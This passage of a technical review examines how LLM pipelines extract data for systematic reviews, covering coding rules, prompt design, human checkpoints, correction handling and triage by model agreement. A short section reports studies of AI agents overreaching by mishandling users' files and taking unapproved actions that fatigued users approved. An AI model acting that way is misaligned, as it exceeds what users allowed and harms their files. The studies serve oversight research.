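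The published coding rules mostly read like a careful reviewer's. For papers on Zika, for example, model code offered only on request does not count as available. But the agent wrote a separate set of rules for each of four diseases, and the sets contradict each other. If a model includes the isolation of patients but no quarantine, the Ebola and SARS rules assign it to "Other", while the Zika and Lassa rules assign it to "Quarantine". Anyone who pooled the four tables would find a difference between diseases that comes only from the coding. A researcher who confirms the sets one at a time could easily miss the conflict, because each looks sensible by itself.

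The developers tested ReviewPilot on the epidemiologists' data that AgentSLR also used, with three inexpensive models: gpt-6-luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Screening covered 5,614 records, and extraction covered five fields in 178 papers. They compared ReviewPilot with AgentSLR and with a single prompt with the same criteria and field definitions. The scores below are ranges across the three models. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for included and for excluded records.

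| Set-up | Screening macro F1 | Extraction F1 | Right value with an excerpt located in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.567–0.696 | 0.761–0.771 | 0.528–0.561 |
| AgentSLR | 0.654–0.717 | 0.735–0.751 | 0.405–0.449 |
| ReviewPilot | 0.757–0.776 | 0.777–0.788 | 0.703–0.714 |

Screening improved substantially. Extraction improved by only 1.5 to 1.7 points over the single prompt, and some of that could be chance because each set-up was run only once. Both set-ups had the same field definitions, so the gain is roughly what the coding rules and format checks added. The interventions field, which has 17 options, remained the hardest, with an F1 below 0.6 for every model. AgentSLR also ran with a lower reasoning setting than its developers chose, which may have reduced its scores.

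These results may overstate how well ReviewPilot would do on a new review, because the developers refined the screening procedure and the Prompt Agent's instructions using scores on the same data. All three set-ups in the experiment were automatic, so it did not measure what a researcher's edits add, although editing and confirming are the point of the design.

The label "verified" also needs care, because the software attaches it to a field when it finds at least one of the model's quoted excerpts in the text of the PDF. Suppose the model records 197 as the number randomised in the insomnia trial and quotes "We analysed 197 participants". The field counts as verified because that sentence is in the paper, but the value is wrong. The label rules out an invented quotation, but a person still has to judge whether the quotation supports the value.

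A case study on human-computer interaction included a field for the real participant count, defined as the total number of people across all of a paper's user studies. Under the coding rules, someone who took part in two studies counted once, and people who only rated a system's output also counted. The researchers checked 11 papers, some of which they had picked because the count was missing. They corrected three values, and some of these corrections filled in counts that the papers had reported but the extraction had left blank, even though the field was well defined.

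### How much expert prompting matters

Some popular prompting techniques add no information about the task. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested two of them on 36 sepsis studies. One prompt began with "Let's think step by step", and another had the model look for problems in its answer and improve it. The team ran GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times each, and two reviewers judged the output.

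For background items such as study design, the share of values without errors was between 82% and 92% with the plain prompt, and the alternative prompts changed it by between −1.4 and +3.4 percentage points. The one large effect was on clinical outcomes, where self-review raised Gemini's share from 27.8% to 63.0%. But the confidence intervals were very wide, and Claude reached 80.7% with the plain prompt. Self-review also roughly doubled the processing time. All three models date from 2024, and newer models often reason without being told to, so these prompt phrases probably matter even less now.

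Prompts that describe the task better have had larger effects. In the test by Li and colleagues, listing the outcomes of interest in the prompt helped all three models. It raised recall by an average of 14.8 percentage points and lowered precision by only 0.8, whereas merging the three models' answers raised recall by 5.9 points.

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) compared an expert's prompt with prompts that the models wrote themselves. The models extracted data from papers on how strongly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein in heart muscle. Many of these papers were decades old, with brief methods sections and outdated terms. The models had to find two binding constants and five facts about the experiment, such as the temperature and the form of the protein.

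With the expert's prompt and 18 papers, GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of the items right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Opus 4.7 90.6%. Four other models averaged 86.4%. Overall, the seven models nearly always found the binding constants but identified the form of the protein in only 80.7% of cases.

Each model then searched for prompting advice and the field's terminology, wrote three prompts and merged them into one. The researchers ran these merged prompts five times on eight of the papers. GPT-5.5 fell from 95.6% with the expert's prompt to 90.3% with its own. Opus, which the paper identifies as version 4.7 in some places and 4.8 in others, fell by 4.8 points to 85.5%. The other five models scored between 57.8% and 74.5%. Gemini lost 32.5 points after failing to run the searches it had been told to do.

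Romanov and colleagues' conclusion that the models' prompts were almost as effective as the expert's is fair only for the two best models. Even GPT-5.5's error rate roughly doubled without the expert's prompts, from 4.4% to 9.7%. The comparison was also demanding, because the expert, Niederer, had led the 2006 review that supplied the reference values, and few teams have an expert who knows the material so well.

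When models drafted the prompts instead of the expert, accuracy averaged over the models fell by 27.5 points for the measurement method and by 2.1 points for the form of the protein. The expert's prompt probably contained more help with recognising methods. Resemblance to the expert's prompt predicted accuracy poorly. The model whose prompt came second on a 38-point comparison ranked only fifth in extraction. A team that lets a model draft its prompt should test the prompt on papers, because a draft that looks thorough can still work badly.

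### Using several models to find unclear definitions

The same study shows that repeating runs and comparing models can expose problems in the instructions or the reference answers. With the expert's prompt, 76.4% of items were right in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five, and 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others. Kimi K2.6 scored 95.2% in one run and about 80% or less in the other four. When nearly all the models' answers differed from the reference, the reference was sometimes wrong. The researchers found an incorrect conversion factor, an incorrect temperature and magnesium values attached to the wrong measurements.

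In a further test, the models judged whether ten papers on brain organoids, small lab-grown clumps of brain tissue, met 23 reporting criteria. Two scientists with PhD-level training judged the same papers and agreed on only 79.1% of the decisions. Seven criteria accounted for two-thirds of their disagreements. A team that saw this in a pilot should rewrite the definitions of those seven criteria before concluding that the models are at fault.

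Romanov and colleagues compared the models' majority answers with the two scientists' answers in cases where the scientists agreed. The majority answer from five runs of one model matched the scientists in 89.2% of cases, and the majority answer from five different models matched them in 93.3%. When all five runs of a model gave the same answer, it matched the scientists 93.2% of the time, compared with 65.0% for a four-to-one split and 55.2% for a three-to-two split. A team can use such splits during a pilot to find ambiguous definitions with little effort, and after the main run to decide which values to check.

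### Interviewing an expert first

ReviewPilot drafts the rules and asks a person to approve them. In *PERELMAN*, Sherki, Merkulov and colleagues (2025) instead plan to have their software first interview an expert about the target values, inclusion criteria, units and conversions, then use the answers in every later stage. The interview component was still in development when they published in December 2025, so nobody has shown that it works.

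The team tested how adding an expert's knowledge to the prompt by hand affected accuracy. The task was to extract battery measurements from 24 papers on a cathode material, and about 70% of the values came from charts. The improved prompt defined each value, described the kind of plot in which it usually appears and explained how an expert would read that plot. Accuracy on discharge capacity rose from 4.55% to 80.95%, and accuracy on maximum voltage rose from 31.82% to 95.65%. Accuracy on efficiency reached only 36.36%.

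The comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompt, because the improved version also used figures that an expert had selected and the team had cropped and turned upright. The idea is still promising because an expert knows things that papers rarely spell out, such as which of two similar curves shows the first charging cycle. A draft based on abstracts is unlikely to include such details, and a person who only approves the draft may not notice they are missing.

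### How specifications fail

A rule that works on the pilot papers can fail on others. Kataoka and colleagues had GPT-4o write field descriptions from the protocol and extraction manual of an insomnia review, then refined them on trials from that review. GPT-4o extracted 72.3% of values correctly from the review's trials and 61.6% from five trials found in a later search. A drop is expected after tuning, but five trials are too few to measure it precisely, and they may have been harder. With the same prompts, a newer model, o3, extracted 75.3% of values correctly from those five trials.

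Limits on prompt revisions reduce this risk. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) describes a system in which agents refine a prompt on six papers and test it on a seventh, repeating this until each of the seven has been the test paper. A revision may add or change at most two sentences, and it may not name anything specific to one paper or alter the fields. The system then keeps the prompt with the highest F1 on its test paper. This selection method is weak because each prompt had a different test paper, and the winning prompt may have had the easiest one.

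Testing the final prompt on fresh papers, as in the baseline test, avoids the problem. Murton, Boulton and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Large‐Language Models for Efficient Data Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, refined their prompts on one set of trials and tested them on another. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* applies the same principle to screening. The researchers divided the original review into development and test sets, then used later updates of the review for validation.

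Changing a definition during the run can mix two quantities in one column. Suppose the team on the insomnia review records the number analysed for the first 300 of 500 papers, then switches to the number randomised. Every value may be correct under the rule in force at the time, but the column is unusable because nobody can tell which quantity a row contains. The team has to process the first 300 papers again, and ReviewPilot marks affected results as outdated until someone reruns them. A late change is also suspicious if the team has already seen the pooled results, since the new definition might favour a conclusion the team likes. Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing the final manual before extraction begins, which at least makes later changes visible.

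Some fields require information that the papers don't contain. Part of the reference data that Kataoka and colleagues used had come from direct requests to the trials' authors, so no prompt could have recovered it from the text. Pressing a model for an answer can lead it to fill in fields that should stay empty. In one of their methods, GPT-4o extracted four fields at a time, then retried each empty field individually. It left blank only 2.76% of the fields that should have been empty. The same method reached 96.3% accuracy on ten other trials, where few values were missing, so a pilot on papers that report everything would not have revealed the problem.

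A schema should let the model leave a field empty and should record why. In ReviewPilot's participant count, an empty field can mean that the paper had no user study or that it had one and did not report the number, so the column doesn't show how often researchers omit this number. A separate yes-or-no field for whether the paper had a user study would fix this. If the pilot shows that most papers don't report a value, better prompts won't help. The team can write to the papers' authors, as the Cochrane handbook recommends, or drop the field before the full run.

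## Placing checkpoints and corrections during the run

A pipeline with a clear schema can still misread a plot or drop a relevant paper. People can catch such errors at several points between the PDF and the finished table, and the point they choose determines how much work the repair takes. A sensible rule is to check early for errors that spread to many values or permanently delete values, and late for errors that affect a single value. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because the teams that build these systems haven't compared early and late checking on the same errors.

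### Four kinds of checkpoint

Checkpoints differ in what the person sees, what they can change, and how much of the work waits for them.

| Checkpoint | What the person sees | What the person can change | What waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking approval | a proposed plan, setting or action | nothing, only yes or no | the next stage |
| Editable draft | a plan, a schema or a filled-in record | any part of the draft | usually the next stage |
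| Correction of an intermediate result | for example, the axis limits of a plot | the intermediate result, from which software recalculates the values | at most the stages that use it |
| Final merge decision | the finished result beside the existing data | accept, reject or send back | entry into the shared dataset |

Real systems often combine these. For example, ReviewPilot's editable drafts also serve as blocking approvals. Amazon's Bedrock Agents separate the two, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). One mode only lets the person confirm an action, while the other returns control so that the person can modify the action's parameters or add context. The second mode suits data extraction better because a reviewer who finds a misread plot needs to correct the values, not just reject them.

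A checkpoint for extracted data should show the original table or figure, since a summary of the pipeline's work can contain the same error as the values. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people supervise an agent that operated a web browser. One participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

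Most agents don't let users check or correct their work during the run. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation at the end as the dominant arrangement, where the agent works from start to finish and the user inspects only the result. In a data extraction pipeline, that result is the table, and some errors take the most work to repair once they reach it.

### A misread axis in SALSA

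SALSA, the software that Schertzer and colleagues described in September 2026, shows why. In the invented membrane paper, four of the six conductivities appear only in a plot. Suppose its vertical axis runs from 60 to 100 mS/cm, the print is blurred, and the software reads the lowest label as 80. In simplified form, it converts the height of each marker into a conductivity like this:

conductivity = lowest label + (highest label − lowest label) × height

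Height is 0 at the bottom of the axis and 1 at the top. The marker for M1 at 250 hours is at a height of 0.525, so its true value is 60 + 40 × 0.525 = 81. With the misread label, the software calculates 80 + 20 × 0.525 = 90.5. The other three points are miscalculated in the same way.

| Membrane and ageing time | Marker height | True value (mS/cm) | Value with the misread axis (mS/cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
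| M1, 250 h | 0.525 | 81 | 90.5 |
| M1, 500 h | 0.350 | 74 | 87.0 |
| M2, 250 h | 0.375 | 75 | 87.5 |
| M2, 500 h | 0.325 | 73 | 86.5 |

None of the wrong values looks absurd. M1 started at 92, so the dataset would show it keeping 95% of its conductivity after 500 hours instead of the actual 80%. An attentive reviewer might notice that M2 seems to improve from 78 to 87.5 in a solution that should damage it.

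If the user corrects the axis limit, the software recalculates all four points. A user who corrects the finished table instead has to reread each marker against the axis, type in four numbers, and update anything calculated from them. For a plot of five membranes at 12 ageing times, the user would have to correct 60 numbers in the table, compared with one axis limit.

SALSA's chart-reading route calculates data values from two separate results, the axis calibration from a component called ChartDete and the traced series from another called LineFormer. A single correction to either result therefore updates every point that depends on it. For example, correcting a swapped legend label reassigns a whole series to the right membrane. The user can also crop a figure that has several panels.

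When a vision-language model reads numbers directly from an image, there is no stored axis limit to correct and no formula to recalculate the values. If the model misjudges the axis, the user has to edit the numbers one by one or try the figure again. This limitation comes more from the set-up than from the models themselves. A developer could have the model return the axis labels and marker positions separately and use ordinary code to calculate the values, which would let the user correct the axis.

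Schertzer and colleagues report no accuracy trial. They demonstrate the software on ten highly cited articles, from which it extracted text, tables and figures, and on membrane papers like the invented one. So it is unknown how often the chart-reading route misreads an axis, how often users notice, and whether the vision model makes fewer errors to begin with. If the vision model makes far fewer, it could produce the better table even though its errors are harder to repair.

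### Accuracy against ease of correction

*Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* suggests that possibility is realistic. It compares two ways of extracting curves that show which properties of dark matter an experiment has ruled out. One is a pipeline with fixed steps for reading text, tables and figures, choosing among the results and converting units. The other is an agent that decides how to read each paper, writes code to calibrate axes, and checks its results against the text.

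The test used 329 papers whose curves a human curator had digitised. An extraction succeeded if its mass range and the reference's overlapped by more than 90% and at least 90% of the compared values agreed within a factor of two. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the agent succeeded in 52.6% of eligible comparisons and the fixed pipeline in 20.9%. On the 248 papers where both could be scored, the rates were 54.8% and 21.0%. The pipeline did worse even though its developers had refined it on papers from the same test.

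The agent did better partly because it could interpret physics that the fixed steps weren't designed to handle. For one paper, the pipeline gave the correct equation for turning a decay rate into a coupling strength but didn't convert the values, while the agent did. A team that chose the fixed pipeline because its steps are easier to inspect would have had many more curves to correct. The best design is probably an agent that saves its axis calibration and conversions in a form people can edit, but the study didn't test one.

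Whichever method produces the curve, a person makes the final merge decision. The software draws the repository's plot with all existing limits in grey and the proposed one in red, so an expert can judge the proposal without reading code. Labels in the proposal's title mark low confidence or a doubtful unit convention.

This late checkpoint works much better for some errors than for others. During development, the language model and the conversion code sometimes both took the square root of a squared quantity, or neither did. Curves that the software had read correctly were then off by about eight orders of magnitude. An expert would see such an error in the plot at once. The developers fixed the cause by having the model return values exactly as plotted and the code convert them once. After that, the results for one affected paper agreed with the reference to within about 10%.

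Small errors are much harder to see in such a plot. For one experiment, the pipeline followed the printed curve but missed a statistical adjustment the experimenters had applied. The pipeline's values typically differed from the experimenters' by about 7%, and the agent's by about 1%. On a plot that spans many powers of ten, a 7% difference is practically invisible. In another case, the agent extracted a paper's optimised limit when the repository had used the conservative one. Both curves are real results, so only someone who reads the paper can tell which one belongs in the repository.

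### Where to check and where to repair

These cases suggest that an error that spreads is often easy to detect late, because any affected value can reveal it, but takes more work to repair. If a reviewer can trace a suspicious value back to the axis, correct it and rerun that stage, checking the finished table may be enough. SALSA lets users rerun single stages, which makes this possible in principle.

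Checking one value per plot isn't always enough. In the membrane example, the agent would record a marker at 98, near the top of the axis, as 99, which a reviewer could easily accept. Checking one high and one low marker would reveal the misread label.

Errors that remove data may leave no trace in the finished table. SALSA filters tables and figures for relevance before it digitises them, using the user's instructions, captions and content. If the filter drops the ageing plot, the membrane table has two rows that look fine. In the AgentSLR tests, human decisions on abstracts saved relevant papers that inspecting the final table could not have recovered. To find such losses, someone has to look at at least a sample of the rejected papers and figures.

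| Error | What it affects | Visible in the finished table? | Where to check | Where to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant paper rejected | every value in the paper | no | rejected papers | screening decision |
| Relevant figure filtered out | every point in the figure | at most as a gap | rejected figures | filter |
| Ambiguous field definition | a whole column | sometimes, as an odd pattern | pilot papers | definition, followed by a rerun |
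| Misread axis | every point in the plot | often | the plot, or a high and a low value | axis limits |
| Swapped legend labels | two or more series | sometimes | the plot | series labels |
| One misread digit in a table | one value | only by comparison with the paper | finished table | the value itself |

Suppose a project has 100 plots with 20 points each, and the software has misread five axes. Checking the axes early means looking at 100 plots and making five corrections, while checking every point in the table later means 2,000 comparisons and up to 100 corrections. The axis check would miss other errors, such as a marker the software attached to the wrong line, so it reduces the later work but doesn't replace it.

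### Corrections that improve later extractions

Some systems also use corrections to improve extraction from other papers. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SCILIRE. The user starts with batches of up to ten papers and corrects the records. This pilot phase continues for about 50 to 100 papers or until the user is satisfied. For each new paper, the software finds the corrected paper with the most similar wording and adds its record to the prompt as a worked example. After the pilot phase, the software processes the remaining papers at scale.

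The team first tested this with simulated corrections, using the reference answers from 18 existing datasets in place of a user's edits. With GPT-5, the average F1 score for whole records, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 16.28 without examples to 22.47 with all available examples. The gain was worthwhile, but most records still needed work, and scores fell on three datasets.

Bölücü and colleagues also report an average of 28.42 with 100 corrected papers to draw on and conclude that this number generally works best, but that average covers only the ten datasets with more than 100 papers. On those ten, the average was 19.7 without examples and 28.4 with ten corrected papers. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the first ten papers, which is encouraging for small teams. The simulation assumed perfect corrections. In real use, a mistaken correction could become the example for later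 papers and cause errors in them too.

Four groups of scientists then used SCILIRE for their own projects. The table compares their first pilot round, without examples, with their last.

| Project | Values edited, first round | Values edited, last round | Minutes per paper, first round | Minutes per paper, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 30% | 20% | 6 | 7 |
| Environmental studies | 35% | 3% | 13 | 3 |
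| Biochemistry | 7% | 5% | 11 | 3 |
| Medical manufacturing | 12% | 25% | 6 | 9 |

According to the paper's text, both edits and time fell in three of the four projects, but its figures show that time fell in only two. These drops are also hard to interpret, because users get faster with practice, papers vary in difficulty, and users who trust the software more may check less and so make fewer edits.

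*MetaBeeAI* (Parkinson, Cerbone and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses reviewers' findings to revise its prompts. The team used it on 924 papers about bees and pesticides, asking three questions about each: which bee species the researchers tested, which pesticides and doses they used, and whether they studied any additional stressors. Thirteen experts reviewed the answers for 180 of the papers. Their screen showed the PDF next to the model's answer, its reasoning and the relevant passages, and they could rate the answer and enter a better one.

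The reviews revealed repeated errors. For example, the pipeline tended to invent an additional stressor when a paper had none. The team made the prompts more specific, added examples and defined a standard phrase for missing information. In a second run, the answers scored significantly higher on four of five measures, including accuracy and completeness. A language model did the scoring, and much of the gain came from better formatting and more specific answers, so it's unclear how many factual errors disappeared. Parkinson and colleagues describe the exercise as diagnostic, not as a definitive test of accuracy. Correcting a prompt is still attractive because one revision applies to all 924 papers, including the 744 that no expert had reviewed.

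STRUCTSENSE provides the most direct comparison of runs with and without a person. Chhetri, Chen and colleagues (2025) built it from four agents. One extracts data, one matches terms to a standard vocabulary, one judges the result, and one takes in human feedback, which can be a direct correction or advice in ordinary language. The team tested three models on neuroscience tasks, which included listing the datasets, models and tools that papers describe and converting a mood questionnaire into 39 structured fields.

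| Model | Resources, F1 without a person | Resources, F1 with a person | Questionnaire, F1 without a person | Questionnaire, F1 with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Human feedback helped every model list resources, mainly by recovering items the pipeline had missed. It helped much less with the questionnaire, where Claude had nothing left to improve and GPT-4o-mini omitted the same fields, such as the title and instructions, with or without feedback. Feedback also didn't change how often the models matched terms to the right vocabulary entry. The models reported full confidence in incomplete questionnaires, so a checkpoint triggered only by low reported confidence would have missed these gaps. The results come from a single questionnaire and a small set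 of tasks, but they show that human feedback doesn't always correct important errors.

### Waiting and repeated approvals

A blocking checkpoint takes time as well as attention. MetaBeeAI took about 16 hours to convert its PDFs and another 31 to extract the answers. If a run like that stops for approval on a Friday evening, it may sit idle until Monday. Correcting intermediate results doesn't have to cause such delays, because the pipeline can continue with other papers while one plot waits for a person.

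The dark matter project shows how long extracted data can wait for a merge decision. The fixed pipeline has been processing new papers since summer 2026, but its developers have deliberately merged none of its proposals into the community's repository. They consider the question of who should govern AI-generated scientific data unsolved. They also haven't measured how much work the system saves its reviewers. A strict final checkpoint that keeps errors out also delays correct data until someone has the time and authority to decide.

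*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose general-purpose agents browse the web and work with files. The user can edit the plan before the agents start, interrupt them at any time, and approve risky actions. On 162 test questions, the agents completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written plan for each task. They asked the simulated user for help in only 10% of tasks.

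The simulated user gave more help than the small number of requests suggests. Besides answering them, it commented on the plans beforehand and supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks. It also answered immediately and had information that a real supervisor may lack. The result shows that a knowledgeable helper can add a lot, but not how much a busy scientist would add.

Twelve real users of Magentic-UI were less enthusiastic about some of the interruptions, and complained mainly about waiting. Half of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, and three found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had requested themselves. Four wanted to change a step that the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there. In an extraction pipeline, this would let a user correct an axis and recalculate the points. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces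 a test in which users add, revise or withdraw instructions during web tasks, and describes earlier work on how agents handle such changes as "remarkably sparse".

Having people approve an agent's plan has mixed effects. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested people's involvement in planning and in step-by-step execution on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. Involvement in planning improved the plan in a task where it was initially flawed. But it also lowered calibrated trust, the rate at which people trust a good plan and distrust a faulty one. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old in 2025, so flawed plans were probably more common than they would be now. For extraction, the study supports focusing human approval on plans that are likely to be wrong, such as the first schema for an unfamiliar field.

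Repeated approvals can also stop working as checks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve an agent's actions one by one allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of these incidents, in some cases because users had turned off prompts that could number in the hundreds per session. In 31 of the reports, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do.

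These studies concern agents that act on a user's computer, where approving one action can delete a folder. A wrong conductivity value is less dramatic, but an extraction run can produce many more decisions, so the same fatigue seems likely. Magentic-UI limits the number of approval requests by sorting actions according to whether the user can undo them. It always requires approval for irreversible actions, never requires it for harmless ones such as scrolling, and uses a language model to determine whether the rest need it. A pipeline that saves its intermediate results can undo almost everything it does before publication. It can therefore reserve blocking approvals for merging data into a shared repository and starting an expensive run, and accept corrections at the other checkpoints at any time.

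### Corrections that go out of date

A correction can also invalidate work that people have already done. Suppose a colleague has approved all six rows for the membrane paper before someone notices the misread axis. After the correction, four of those approvals are for numbers no longer in the table, and any average or chart that used the old numbers is wrong. ReviewPilot marks outdated results to handle such cases.

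Rerunning an extraction can also erase corrections. *ExtracTable* (John, Ghanmi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that displays extracted values in an editable grid and marks missing ones in red. Users can revise the schema and run the extraction again, but the new results may overwrite the old ones. The developers plan to let users rerun selected cells and keep the good ones.

Nine people tested ExtracTable and gave it an average usability score of 84.17 out of 100. They took an average of 24 minutes and 40 seconds to find papers and produce a table, and estimated that similar tables had taken them four hours to two weeks by hand. The new tables covered an average of five papers, compared with 11 for the old ones, and the papers were mostly different, so the team couldn't properly assess the quality of the extracted data. The testers evidently found the editable grid pleasant to use,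 but the test doesn't show that they corrected the right cells.

A pipeline can protect corrections by storing each one separately from the model's output, along with the original value, the person's name and the reason. After a rerun, the software can restore the edits whose original value is unchanged and return the others to a person. For example, a reviewer may have changed M2's conductivity from 87.5 to 75 by hand before the axis was corrected. If the rerun also gives 75, the reviewer can drop the edit. If it gives 78, someone has to look at the plot again.

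## Choosing which values a person must check

Even after people have corrected prompts, axes and legends during the run, the finished table may hold thousands of values, and few teams have time to compare each one with its paper. Triage means deciding which values a person will check and which the team will accept unchecked. Teams base that decision on signals, such as whether several models gave the same answer. With the better signals, people find errors several times faster than by checking values at random. But most of these signals measure how consistent a pipeline is, so they can miss errors that the pipeline makes consistently.

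### Coverage against error

A triage rule's coverage is the share of values it accepts unchecked, and its error rate is the share of those accepted values that are wrong. Raising coverage saves work but usually lets in more errors, because the additional values have weaker signals.

In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on 91 papers about AI in brain imaging. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro each filled in the same 22 fields. The table shows what happens if a team accepts an answer once enough models agree on it.

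| Answers accepted unchecked | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers (exact match) |
|---|---|---|
| All four models agree, simple fields only | 26.3% | 3.4% |
| All four models agree | 45.6% | 14.2% |
| At least three models agree | 62.2% | 23.0% |
| One answer is more common than any other | 78.3% | 32.7% |

Exact matching overstates these error rates. When three reviewers also accepted answers with the same meaning, the number of unanimous answers counted as wrong fell from 129 to 43 out of 910 (4.7%).

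A field's complexity mattered at least as much as the number of models that agreed. Unanimous answers matched the reference 96.6% of the time for simple fields, 73.2% for medium ones and 38.1% for complex ones. Three models agreeing on a simple field were right more often (83.5%) than four agreeing on a medium one. Some of this gap may only reflect wording, since the figures count exact matches and harder fields probably allow more ways to phrase an answer. Using one agreement threshold for the whole table still looks like a poor choice.

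Sanlier and colleagues also modelled a mixed rule: accept unanimous answers, look quickly at those on which three models agree, and fully review the rest. They estimate that this saves 59% of the effort. The estimate assumes that a quick look takes a fifth of the effort of a full review, so 330 quick looks and 754 full reviews amount to 820 full reviews instead of 1,994. Nobody timed any reviewers, but the saving would still be about 54% if a quick look took half the effort of a full review.

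Disagreements can also help the reviewer. For 345 items, all four models gave different answers, and for 332 of these, at least one answer had the right meaning. A reviewer who sees all four answers can often choose one and confirm it in the paper.

### Signals and the errors they miss

Each common signal misses a different kind of error, as the invented membrane paper shows.

| Signal | What it flags | An error it can miss |
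|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one model | values that change between runs | the model misreads the axis the same way every time |
| Agreement between models | values on which models differ | parsing drops an exponent, and every model receives the same wrong number |
| Stated confidence | values the model reports as doubtful | the model is sure that "control" means M2 |
| Rule checks | wrong units, totals or ranges | a conductivity of 90.5 instead of 81 |
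| Located source passage | values without a matching quotation | a real number attached to the wrong membrane |
| Known source problems | values from poor figures or conflicting versions of a paper | a misread digit in a clear table |

Repeated runs are easy to obtain, but people can easily put too much trust in their agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to exam questions, with 50 answers from the same model to each question. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed on 77% of the graduate-level science questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. These models date from April 2025, and exam questions are harder than extraction in one respect, because the answer isn't in the text the model is given. In the extraction tests by Romanov and colleagues, unanimous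 runs were right far more often. A team therefore has to measure how often agreeing runs are correct for the fields it extracts.

*A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (Jacobson, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes Elhuyar, a system that extracts data from papers, fits equations to the data and writes a report. A scientist reads the report and refines the question for the next pass. To decide which values a person must check, the system has the model extract every value ten times. The software deletes values that appear in fewer than three runs, sends those that appear in three to five runs to a person, and accepts the rest.

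Sending the middle group to a person makes sense, but deleting the lowest group is risky. A value that appears in only two runs may be invented, or it may be real but hard to find. If the model separates the membrane paper's two overlapping markers in only two of ten runs, Elhuyar deletes a correct row without anyone seeing it.

The pilot can't show how often this happens. Jacobson and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on 64 papers about metals under helium irradiation and kept 14 data points from five papers. They checked all 14 and found them correct. The rule would have sent two of these to a person, and one of the two had the lowest score a value can have without being deleted. They report no check of the deleted values. With so few points, a few lost values could change the pilot's main finding, that an exponential curve fits the growth of helium bubbles in tungsten better than a straight line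 does.

Models' stated confidence has often been unreliable. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) asked models for a confidence score between 0 and 1 with every screening decision. The models that found nearly all the relevant papers often had some of the least reliable scores, and the paper advises against relying on these scores when a single model does the screening.

A confidence score can also use the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text it produces. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared six scores on eight datasets, using open models from 2024 and 2025, and found none that was reliable on every dataset. Agreement between repeated runs was best at separating right answers from wrong ones on seven of the datasets. A score based on the model's probabilities did best on the eighth, a set of structured records,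 which is the format closest to a data table.

Rule checks don't depend on the model's view of its own work. *HUGO-CS* (2026) describes a dataset on cold spray, a process that coats surfaces with fast-moving metal powder. A model went through 3,347 articles and found new experimental data in 1,074. The project keeps an article's output if it has a valid structure, fits the schema and is numerically consistent. People focus on the articles whose output looks most likely to be wrong.

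Simple range checks miss plausible errors, but rules that compare several values can catch some of them. For example, a rule that flags any rise in conductivity during storage would send the misread M2 series to a person. A rule that checks totals would miss swapped group sizes like those Xu and colleagues found, because swapping them doesn't change the sum. Located passages can also let errors through, as ReviewPilot's excerpts showed.

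### Why agreeing models can share an error

Using two models from different companies seems to mimic having two people extract the data independently. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to extract 48 fields from each of eight papers on repeat knee ligament surgery in young patients. Two medical students made the reference answers, and a surgical resident checked them.

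| Result | Fields |
|---|---|
| Both models fully correct | 315 |
| Both partially correct | 28 |
| Both incorrect | 15 |
| One fully correct, the other partially correct or incorrect | 24 |
| One partially correct, the other incorrect | 2 |
| Total | 384 |

The models gave the same correct or partially correct response in 342 fields. Both were fully correct in 315 of these, so the other 27 responses were incomplete. A team that accepted every shared response would accept at least 27 faulty fields, or 7.9%. Vivekanantha and colleagues don't state whether the 15 joint errors were identical. If all of them were, the team would accept 42 faulty fields out of 357, or 11.8%. Most of the incomplete answers lacked a minor detail such as a range. Such an omission matters less than a wrong number but can still keep a study out of a meta-analysis.

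The paper's main result is that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but its own breakdown gives 315 + 24 = 339 (88.3%). The lower figure is the better guide. By that count, a reviewer couldn't have found a complete answer in either output for 45 fields.

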